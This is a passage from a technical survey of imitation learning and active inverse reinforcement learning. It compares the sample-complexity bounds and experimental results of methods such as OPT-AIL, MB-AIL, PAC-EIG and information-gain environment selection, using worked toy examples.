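Here $\mathcal N_R$ and $\mathcal N_Q$ are the sizes of grids that cover the reward and Q-function classes at one step. The generalised eluder coefficient $d_{\rm GEC}$ measures how long a Q-function that fits all past data can keep making wrong predictions about new policies. The theorem assumes that the Q-function class contains the optimal Q-function for every candidate reward, and that applying the Bellman equation to any member gives another member. The second condition is restrictive because enlarging the class can break it.

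Xu, Zhang and colleagues report a saving of a factor of $H$ in demonstrations compared with cloning's worst case, in which the expert is stochastic. For a deterministic expert whose policy may change at every step, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning scales as $H^2\log|\Pi_h|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, where $\Pi_h$ is the class of candidate policies at one step. For small $\varepsilon$, this rate is lower than OPT-AIL's unless the reward class is much smaller than the policy class.

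### Less randomness, less data

MB-AIL, the algorithm of Li, Zhou and Zhang, returns to learning a model of the dynamics. After each episode, it keeps every candidate model whose log-likelihood on the data is within $\beta$ of the best. It then makes an optimistic choice among the remaining models, picking the model and policy that together give the highest value under the current reward.

Suppose 13 of 100 walks on the risky path reached the treasure. With $\beta=2$, the surviving values of $p$ run from about 0.07 to 0.21, and the learner plans with 0.21 if the current reward favours the treasure. The theorem uses a much larger $\beta$, about 81 for 100 candidate models, 100 episodes and $\delta=0.1$, and values of $p$ up to 0.73 would then survive.

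MB-AIL's bounds depend on how random the outcomes are. Let $\sigma_E^2$ be the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate reward, and $\sigma^2$ the largest for any policy that the learner might play. MB-AIL needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2\log\mathcal N_R/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $\sigma^2d_E\log\mathcal N_P/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, plus terms that matter less for small $\varepsilon$. Here $\mathcal N_P$ is the size of the model class, and $d_E$, the eluder dimension, plays the same role as $d_{\rm GEC}$. If nothing is random, both variances are zero and the number of demonstrations grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, but the bound on episodes still contains a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term from the reward player's updates.

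Li, Zhou and Zhang scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, and call their bounds horizon-free because $H$ then appears only in logarithms. They also assume that the dynamics don't change from step to step, which keeps the model class small. The generality of their bounds can make them looser in a tabular environment, where $\log\mathcal N_P$ is of order $S^2A$ and $d_E$ can be of order $SA$. With rewards up to 1 per step, the episode count can then reach $H^2S^3A^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is $SA/H$ times MB-TAIL's, or 8 times in the running example.

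For a deterministic expert in a random environment, the number of demonstrations needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for MB-AIL and $1/\varepsilon$ for behavioral cloning. Li, Zhou and Zhang consider this gap fundamental because cloning only has to match the expert's actions, while adversarial imitation has to match an occupancy measure that also reflects the environment's randomness. However, MB-TAIL matches occupancy measures with demonstrations that grow only as $1/\varepsilon$, because it uses interaction with the environment to average out that randomness. The slower rate seems to come from evaluating the expert by averaging over demonstrations, as MB-AIL and OPT-AIL both do. Li, Zhou and Zhang regard the faster rate as specific to tabular environments. Nobody has yet built an estimator like MB-TAIL's for general function classes, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues list matching MB-TAIL's expert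 rate as a goal for future work.

MB-AIL's advantage over cloning depends on the size of the classes. If only one reward is possible, the learner needs no demonstrations and faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Cloning is better when the expert follows a simple deterministic rule in a complicated, noisy environment.

### How close to optimal?

The demonstration count of MB-AIL is within a factor of $\log\mathcal N_R$ of the lower bound $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$. The claim that its number of episodes is also optimal, for learners with few demonstrations, is weaker than it sounds. The lower bound for episodes is of order

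$$\frac{\sigma^2(\log\mathcal N_P)^2\,e^{-N}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Such a bound has to shrink as the number of demonstrations $N$ grows, because a learner that sees the expert's actions can eventually just clone them. But this one shrinks very fast, and with 10 demonstrations the factor $e^{-N}$ is already 1/22,000. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1/192. At that accuracy, with $\sigma^2=0.1$ and constants ignored, a learner needs at least 3,700 demonstrations, which makes the lower bound for episodes effectively zero. Unless the variance is very small, the bound is informative only for learners that have too few demonstrations to succeed.

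The table puts all the methods in the same units, with rewards of at most 1 per step. In the discounted row, $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$. The table leaves out constants, logarithms of $H$, $A$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and terms that matter only for large $\varepsilon$.

| Source and method | Setting | How it explores | Expert trajectories | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues, OAL | Tabular, finite horizon, deterministic expert | Count-based bonus | $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
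| Xu, Li and colleagues, MB-TAIL | Tabular, finite horizon, deterministic expert | Reward-free exploration | $H^{3/2}S/\varepsilon$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Liu and colleagues, OGAP | Linear mixture, finite horizon | Feature-based bonus | $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Viano and colleagues, BRIG | Linear MDP, finite horizon | Feature-based bonus | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
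| Moulin and colleagues | Linear MDP, discounted, no expert actions | Bonus and heaven state | $W^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ (single feature vectors) | $H^{9/2}d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Xu, Zhang and colleagues, OPT-AIL | General Q-functions, finite horizon | Optimistic choice of Q-function | $H^2\log\mathcal N_R/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d_{\rm GEC}\log(\mathcal N_Q\mathcal N_R)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Li, Zhou and Zhang, MB-AIL | General models, finite horizon, fixed dynamics | Optimistic choice of model | $\sigma_E^2\log\mathcal N_R/\varepsilon^2$, with $\sigma_E^2\le H^2/4$ | $\sigma^2d_E\log\mathcal N_P/\varepsilon^2$, with $\sigma^2\le H^2/4$ |

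Only MB-TAIL gets below $1/\varepsilon^2$ in expert data when the environment is random, and no method does so in episodes.

### From theorems to neural networks

The neural version of OAL dropped its optimism bonus, but the neural version of OPT-AIL keeps its optimism term because the term needs no counts or feature matrices. The rest of the procedure is approximate. The learner takes gradient steps instead of solving each minimisation, measures the Bellman error against a slowly updated copy of its own Q-network, and trains a second network to approximate greedy action choice. The theorem allows for optimisation errors by adding them to the final shortfall, but nobody can measure them for a neural network. The prescribed $\lambda$ also depends on $d_{\rm GEC}$, which is unknown in practice.

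Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks with 1, 4, 7 or 10 expert trajectories, 500,000 interactions and five random seeds. It matched or outperformed cloning and four other recent methods on every task. With a single trajectory, it was the only method to come close to the expert at making a finger spin an object, a two-legged robot run and a one-legged robot hop. The experiments compared whole algorithms, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from optimism.

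The theorem also doesn't explain how one trajectory can be enough. For a reward network with 100,000 weights, $\log\mathcal N_R$ is at least on the order of 100,000, so the theorem would require about 10 million trajectories for a shortfall of 10% of the maximum reward. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) offers a partial explanation. For a special class of tabular environments with known dynamics, it bounds the imitator's total shortfall by the smaller of 1 and $\sqrt{S/N}$, up to constants, regardless of episode length.

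In practice, MB-AIL departs further from its theory. No program can search all neural networks that fit the data for the most optimistic one, so Li, Zhou and Zhang suggest approximating that set with several networks trained on the same data. With 64 expert trajectories, their implementation scored about as well as OPT-AIL on two simulated robots in roughly a third as many steps (60,000 instead of 210,000 on Hopper, 120,000 instead of 320,000 on Walker2d). On Humanoid they report 90,000 steps against 220,000, but OPT-AIL levelled off at a score of about 2,000, compared with the expert's 5,900, so the two step counts can't both refer to expert-level performance.

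Cloning scored only about 340 on Humanoid with the same demonstrations, although its bounds look better than those of its rivals when the expert is deterministic. Li, Zhou and Zhang explain this gap by arguing that rewards are simpler to represent than policies, which they tested on Walker2d by shrinking the networks. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width reduced it from about 4,200 to 700. The policy network was cut more, and may also be harder to train when small, so the test is only weak evidence for their explanation.

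## Where should the expert be asked to demonstrate?

By exploring, a learner can find out more about the dynamics, but it cannot determine exactly what the expert wants. In the two-path example with $p=0.1$, treasure T could still be worth anything from 0 to 10 times as much as item C. One demonstration on a path with $p=0.5$ would show whether T is worth more or less than twice as much as C.

Choosing where to ask for a demonstration matters most when demonstrations are harder to obtain than episodes of practice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robotics lab, which can easily change the weight or friction of the objects its robot handles but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) add that risky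 situations may be rare in ordinary demonstrations, so a learner has to ask about them.

### Asking about a state

Lopes and colleagues proposed the first active method in 2009. Their learner asks for the expert's action in the state where it is least certain how the expert would act. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes later turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee.

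1. The learner draws a finite list of candidate rewards and computes the optimal policy for each, which requires known dynamics.
2. Each candidate votes for its best action in every state, with a weight equal to its current probability. The learner asks in the state where the leading action has the smallest share of the vote.
3. Candidates that disagree with the expert's answer lose weight, but none drops to zero, because the expert sometimes errs.

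(The version with the guarantee sometimes asks in one of two neighbouring states instead, if the vote is clear in both but favours different actions.)

Suppose an environment contains a thousand forks like the one in the two-path example, with known values of $p$ from 0.001 to 1. An expert that values T at $v$ times C takes the risky path wherever $p$ exceeds $1/v$. Asking at the middle fork rules out half of the possible switching points, and repeating this on the remaining forks finds the right one within ten questions.

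With a noisy expert, the probability of choosing the wrong candidate after $t$ answers is at most $N(1-\lambda)^t$, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\lambda$ depends on the noise and on how evenly questions can split the vote. Suppose there are two actions, and the expert errs 10% of the time but the learner assumes an error rate of 20%. Then $\lambda$ is at most 0.094. In that best case, 94 answers are enough to identify the right candidate among a thousand with 90% confidence, and 164 are enough for a million.

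Choosing questions works so well in the fork example because one number, $v$, determines the answers at all the forks. If each fork had its own treasure with an unrelated value, an answer at one would reveal nothing about the others. Melo and Lopes concede that with unrestricted rewards the learner has to sample all states, and choosing questions then helps very little. In Lazzati and colleagues' counterexample, the learner has to search for one odd state for the same reason.

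### Asking until the apprentice is reliable

Uncertainty about the expert's behaviour isn't always worth removing. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, one state has an action worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and an alternative worth 1. In a second state, each of two actions is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. The 2009 rule selects the first state because its uncertainty is higher, at 1 bit compared with 0.86, although the best action there is already certain. A demonstration there would also reveal almost nothing about the reward, because the noisy expert in this example picks the worse action at most once in about 3,000 visits.

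In 2023, Kweon and colleagues proposed requesting whole trajectories that start where the learner expects the expert's actions to be most random. This rule can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with a jail that the expert cannot leave. All actions are equally good in the jail, so the expert acts at random there however much the learner knows. The rule selected the jail as the starting point every time, and the learner gained no useful information.

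Bajgar and colleagues instead propose PAC-EIG (for "probably approximately correct" and "expected information gain"), a rule that scores a question by how much it should reveal about the learner's mistakes. They assume known dynamics and an expert that picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal Q-function and $\beta$ is known.

1. The learner samples rewards from its posterior, the probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations so far.
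2. In each state, its current policy takes the action that is most likely to be optimal.
3. For each sampled reward, it compares this action with every alternative. It labels the comparison "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, and "not correct" otherwise.
4. For each possible start state, it estimates how much a demonstration from there would reduce its uncertainty about these labels, and it asks for the demonstration that would reduce it most.

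A policy that loses less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ by its choice in every state loses less than $\varepsilon$ in total. The learner aims for a policy whose regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under its posterior. As long as no policy meets this standard, there is always a question with an expected information gain of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4A^2(A-1)^3S}.$$

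The initial uncertainty about all the labels is at most $\log 3\cdot SA(A-1)$. Dividing this by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of questions. For small $\varepsilon$, the bound is of order $S^2A^7/(\delta\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$.

With 100 states, four actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this comes to about 1.5 trillion questions. In a 10-by-10 gridworld with two possible start states, a variant of the method met the same standard after 50 questions. The guarantee also depends on the prior and the assumed $\beta$ being right, because its probability is calculated from the learner's own posterior. Bajgar and colleagues call it the first guarantee of its kind for imperfect experts. That is fair for guarantees about the learner's performance, but Melo and Lopes had already proved a bound for noisy answers when the aim is to pick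 the right candidate from a list.

The successful variant weights each mistake by how often the policy visits the state. In this gridworld, the unweighted rule, which the theorem covers, did only about as well as ActiveVaR, a 2018 rule by Brown and colleagues that picks the state where the current policy risks the largest loss. ActiveVaR also roughly matched the new rules in an 8-by-8 gridworld where the start was equally likely to be any state. So the practical gain came from giving less weight to states that the policy seldom reaches, which also helps AceIRL choose where to explore.

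### Asking in a different environment

Asking the expert about other states does not change the dynamics, so it cannot remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore uses demonstrations from the same expert in many tasks. The expert's hidden reward for each state is the same in every task. Each task adds its own reward and may have different dynamics, and the learner knows both. Two hidden rewards lead to the same behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant.

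If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. In every state, one action keeps the expert in place and another moves it to a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a task reward to each state and observes whether the expert stays. The sum of the hidden reward and the task reward is at least 0 if the expert stays and at most 0 if it leaves. For hidden rewards between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.01.

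The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states, but only because one demonstration reveals the expert's choice in every state. If each of those choices is counted as a separate answer, the expert gives seven answers per state. Few real environments would let a learner change the effect of every action in this way.

The learner may also have to take tasks as they come. It then proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates only if that policy loses more than $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards it still considers possible, and plans for the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the rest in a new, slightly smaller one. With $d$ unknown reward parameters, it makes at most

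$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, however many tasks arrive and whatever they are. For $d=40$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 18,000. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 92 before constants. If the person shows single trajectories instead of complete behaviour, the upper bound grows to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

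A learner that makes few mistakes, like one with low regret, may not have identified the reward, because it can copy a demonstration whenever a task repeats.

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can change the task reward but not the dynamics. In the two-path example, it could add a bonus to C and find the bonus at which the expert switches paths, which gives the exact value of $r_C-p\,r_T$. But no bonus can determine $r_C$ and $r_T$ individually, because raising $r_C$ by $p$ and $r_T$ by 1 improves both paths by the same amount. Repeating the test in a second environment with a different $p$ can determine both.

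### What a noisy expert reveals

An expert that is random in the right way gives the same information without any bonuses. An entropy-regularised expert maximises its total reward plus $1/\eta$ times the entropy of its action choices, a measure of how random they are. Its optimal policy is unique and makes better actions exponentially more likely. On the two paths,

$$\log\frac{\text{probability of the safe path}}{\text{probability of the risky path}}=\eta\,(r_C-p\,r_T).$$

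A learner that knows $\eta$ can therefore work out $r_C-p\,r_T$ from how often the expert takes each path. Suppose the difference is 0.5 at $p=0.1$ and −1 at $p=0.4$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.3\,r_T=1.5$, so T is worth 5 and C is worth 1. (The empty field is worth 0 by assumption. If its value were also unknown, the learner could only find the values of C and T relative to it.)

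Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write out all the rewards that explain such an expert in one discounted environment:

$$r(s,a)=\frac1\eta\log\pi^E(a|s)+f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)f(s'),$$

where $f$ can be any function of the state. Compared with the formula for a perfectly rational expert, the logarithm takes the place of the unknown shortfalls $A$. Randomness in the expert's choices thus reveals how much worse each action is, and only the shaping by $f$ remains free.

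*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is linear in known features, with $d$ unknown weights $\theta$. It measures what demonstrations in one environment reveal about these weights by the matrix

$$\mathcal H_P(\theta)=\eta\,\mathbb E\big[A(\tau)A(\tau)^\top\big],$$

where $A(\tau)$ adds up, along an expert trajectory $\tau$, how much each chosen action changes the expected feature totals compared with the policy's average. For the two paths, with $q$ the probability of the safe path and $\theta=(r_C,r_T)$,

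$$\mathcal H_P(\theta)=\eta\,q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}1&-p\\-p&p^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix carries information only in the direction $(1,-p)$, which spans the environment's identifiable subspace, the part of the reward that the expert's behaviour there can reveal. The subspace depends on the dynamics but not on the reward, although the reward affects how much a demonstration reveals within it through $q(1-q)$, which is largest when the expert finds the two paths equally good.

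### How fast one environment gives up its part

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how many demonstrations it takes to learn this part in one known environment. Their estimator minimises

$$V^*(\theta)-\langle\theta,\hat\phi\rangle,$$

where $V^*(\theta)$ is the best regularised value under $\theta$ and $\hat\phi$ is the average feature total in $n$ demonstrations. If $\hat\phi$ were exact, the minimum would be at the true weights. The error in $\hat\phi$, of order $1/\sqrt n$, tilts the function and shifts its minimum by an amount of the same order. Near its minimum the function is almost quadratic, so the excess loss grows with the square of that shift and is only of order $1/n$. Earlier analyses had given $1/\sqrt n$.

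It is hard to show that the quadratic approximation holds for a finite number of demonstrations, because the function's curvature, $\mathcal H_P(\theta)$, changes with $\theta$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it changes slowly enough for the approximation to hold once $n$ is above a threshold. They also prove that no estimator can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model.

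Random outcomes make the estimator statistically less efficient, because it depends on where the expert ends up, which is partly luck. Suppose 40 of 100 demonstrations take the risky path with $p=0.1$, and six reach the treasure instead of the expected four. The loss then keeps falling as the estimates of C and T rise together in the ratio of $p$ to 1, so both end up at the edge of the permitted range. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* prevents this by removing the part of $\hat\phi$ that lies outside the identifiable subspace. A maximum-likelihood estimator would use only the 60 to 40 split between the paths, not the number of demonstrations that reached the treasure. But under random dynamics its optimisation problem is no longer convex, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and efficient to compute.

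### Choosing environments by information gain

A learner that can choose among several environments should request demonstrations in those where they will reveal what its other demonstrations have not. Environment design, proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues in 2024, picks the dynamics under which the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards*, it needed fewer demonstrations than random choice but has no theoretical guarantee. It also requires a lot of computation, because choosing among 100 environments in round 50 requires solving roughly 5,000 planning problems.

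*Inferring Transferable Rewards* replaces this search with a rule based on the matrices above. The learner has a finite set of environments with the same reward and different dynamics, and it must be able to plan in each one. It aims to learn a reward that leads to good policies in all of them.

1. In a warm-up phase, the learner goes through the environments in turn (round-robin) and collects $m$ expert trajectories in each round.
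2. It estimates $\theta$ from all the demonstrations so far and adds up the matrices $\mathcal H_P$ of the environments it has used. The sum, $\mathcal H_k$, measures how much it already knows in each direction.
3. For every available environment, it computes the information gain
$$g_k(P)=\big\|\mathcal H_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal H_P\,\mathcal H_k^{-1/2}\big\|,$$
the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions, between what a new round would add and what the learner already has.
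4. It asks for the next demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain, updates its estimates and returns to step 3.

Suppose the learner has seen many demonstrations at $p=0.1$, so it knows $r_C-0.1\,r_T$ but neither value separately. It can choose a new path with $p=0.2,0.3,\dots,0.9$. At $p=0.2$, the expert faces nearly the same choice as before. At $p=0.9$ the choice is very different, but with C worth 1, T worth 5 and $\eta=2$, the expert takes the risky path 99.9% of the time, so the learner gains little from watching. The best option is $p=0.4$, where one demonstration gives about four times as much information about the separate values as at $p=0.2$, and 16 times as much as at $p=0.9$.

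Each choice leaves less to gain. The determinant argument that limits the total uncertainty of an optimistic explorer also shows that, after $j$ active rounds, the gain of every environment is at most of order $d_U/j$. Here $d_U$ is the number of dimensions that all the environments together can identify. A policy's shortfall is at most the gain times the remaining estimation error, which is of order $d_\star/m$, where $d_\star$ is at least $d_U/\eta$ and is larger when outcomes are random. If the warm-up takes at most half of the $n$ rounds and $m$ is not too large, the shortfall in the worst environment is therefore at most of order

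$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}$$

up to logarithms. It falls as one over the total number of trajectories and doesn't depend on how many environments are available. Only the length of the warm-up does. The corresponding bound for going round-robin throughout has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, because such a learner keeps returning to environments with nothing left to reveal.

For an environment outside the set, the bound contains an extra term for the directions that no available environment can identify, and more demonstrations never reduce this term.

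The fast rate also depends on counting the entropy bonus as part of performance. At $p=0.1$, underestimating $r_C-p\,r_T$ by 0.2 lowers the learner's regularised value by 0.0088, and underestimating it by 0.1 lowers the value by 0.0021, about a quarter as much. Ordinary reward falls by 0.043 and 0.021 in the same two cases, so halving the error only halves that loss. The learner's ordinary reward should therefore approach the expert's at a rate closer to $1/\sqrt{nm}$.

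### A warm-up that theory needs and practice doesn't

The theorem applies only after the warm-up has collected enough information in every identifiable direction. The required amount grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Even with only two unknown values and two environments ($p=0.1$ and $p=0.4$), the bound on the warm-up is more than 40 million demonstrations when $\eta=2$ and $\delta=0.1$.

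The proof requires the warm-up because the learner computes the gains from its estimate of $\theta$, and a bad estimate could make an uninformative environment look informative. The warm-up therefore has to last until the estimated matrices are within a constant factor of the true ones, and the proof uses a worst-case bound on how fast they can change. In the experiments, the warm-up took a third of the budget, and dropping it usually gave better results.

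One likely reason, which *Inferring Transferable Rewards* also suggests, is that the active rule starts by going wherever it has no information. Its estimate of $\theta$ may be poor at that stage, but the directions each environment can reveal don't depend on $\theta$, so the learner knows them from the start. Nobody has proved this explanation yet.

### Results in random environments and mazes

The controlled experiments use sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In a uniformly diverse set, rewards transfer about equally badly between all pairs of environments. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some environments resemble each other and others are unlike the rest. The table shows the worst shortfall over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 expert trajectories, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

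| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active selection helps most when some environments add more information than others. In the uniformly diverse sets, it chose each environment about equally often, much as round-robin does. The paper's bounds imply an advantage for active selection only when there are more environments than identifiable dimensions. That is very unlikely with ten environments and 20 states, so the bounds don't explain the gain in the arbitrarily diverse sets.

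Rewards learned in a single environment transferred worse than cloned policies in both kinds of set. Learning a reward worked better than cloning a policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

A further test uses 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and randomly placed walls. All share the same start and the same three goals, whose values the learner has to find. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case shortfall that round-robin reached with 100, one from each maze. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

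The active rule often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block all three goals but leave the rest open, the expert wanders at random. The expert would favour better squares if there were any, so its wandering shows the learner that ordinary squares are all worth the same, which the learner didn't know beforehand. The expert also behaves randomly in the jail, but this is uninformative because the learner already knows that no action there makes a difference.

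### Exploring and asking at the same time

None of these methods chooses both where to explore and where to ask the expert for demonstrations. The table gives the amount of expert data in each bound, without constants.

| Method | What the learner chooses | Dynamics | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and Lopes | State | Known | $\log(N/\delta)/\lambda$ single answers |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Start state | Known | $S^2A^7/(\delta\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ single answers |
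| Amin and colleagues, designed tasks | Dynamics and task reward | Known | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ complete policies |
| Amin and colleagues, given tasks | Nothing | Known | $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ complete policies |
| Environment design | Dynamics | Known | No bound |
| *Inferring Transferable Rewards* | Dynamics, from a finite set | Known | $d_\star d_U/\varepsilon$ trajectories, after the warm-up |
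| AceIRL | Exploration policy | Learned by exploring | One answer at every step |

AceIRL comes closest, but it queries the expert wherever it travels, so it suits an expert whose answers are free.

Combining the two is harder than running one after the other, because errors about the dynamics distort what the learner infers from the expert. Suppose the learner knows the expert's choice probabilities exactly at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.4$, but estimates those $p$ values as 0.13 and 0.37. Solving the two equations gives 6.25 for the treasure instead of 5. If the paths were more alike, with true values of 0.1 and 0.2 and estimates of 0.13 and 0.17, the answer would be 12.5. Choosing environments that differ strongly therefore also reduces the effect of model errors on the inferred reward, a benefit the selection rule doesn't take into account.

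A simple combination would explore every available environment without a reward and then select among them by information gain. This makes sense if the learner can practice easily, but the amount of exploration grows with the number of environments, unlike the bound on expert data. Exploring only the promising environments would take less practice, but the learner can't tell which ones are promising until it knows something about their dynamics.
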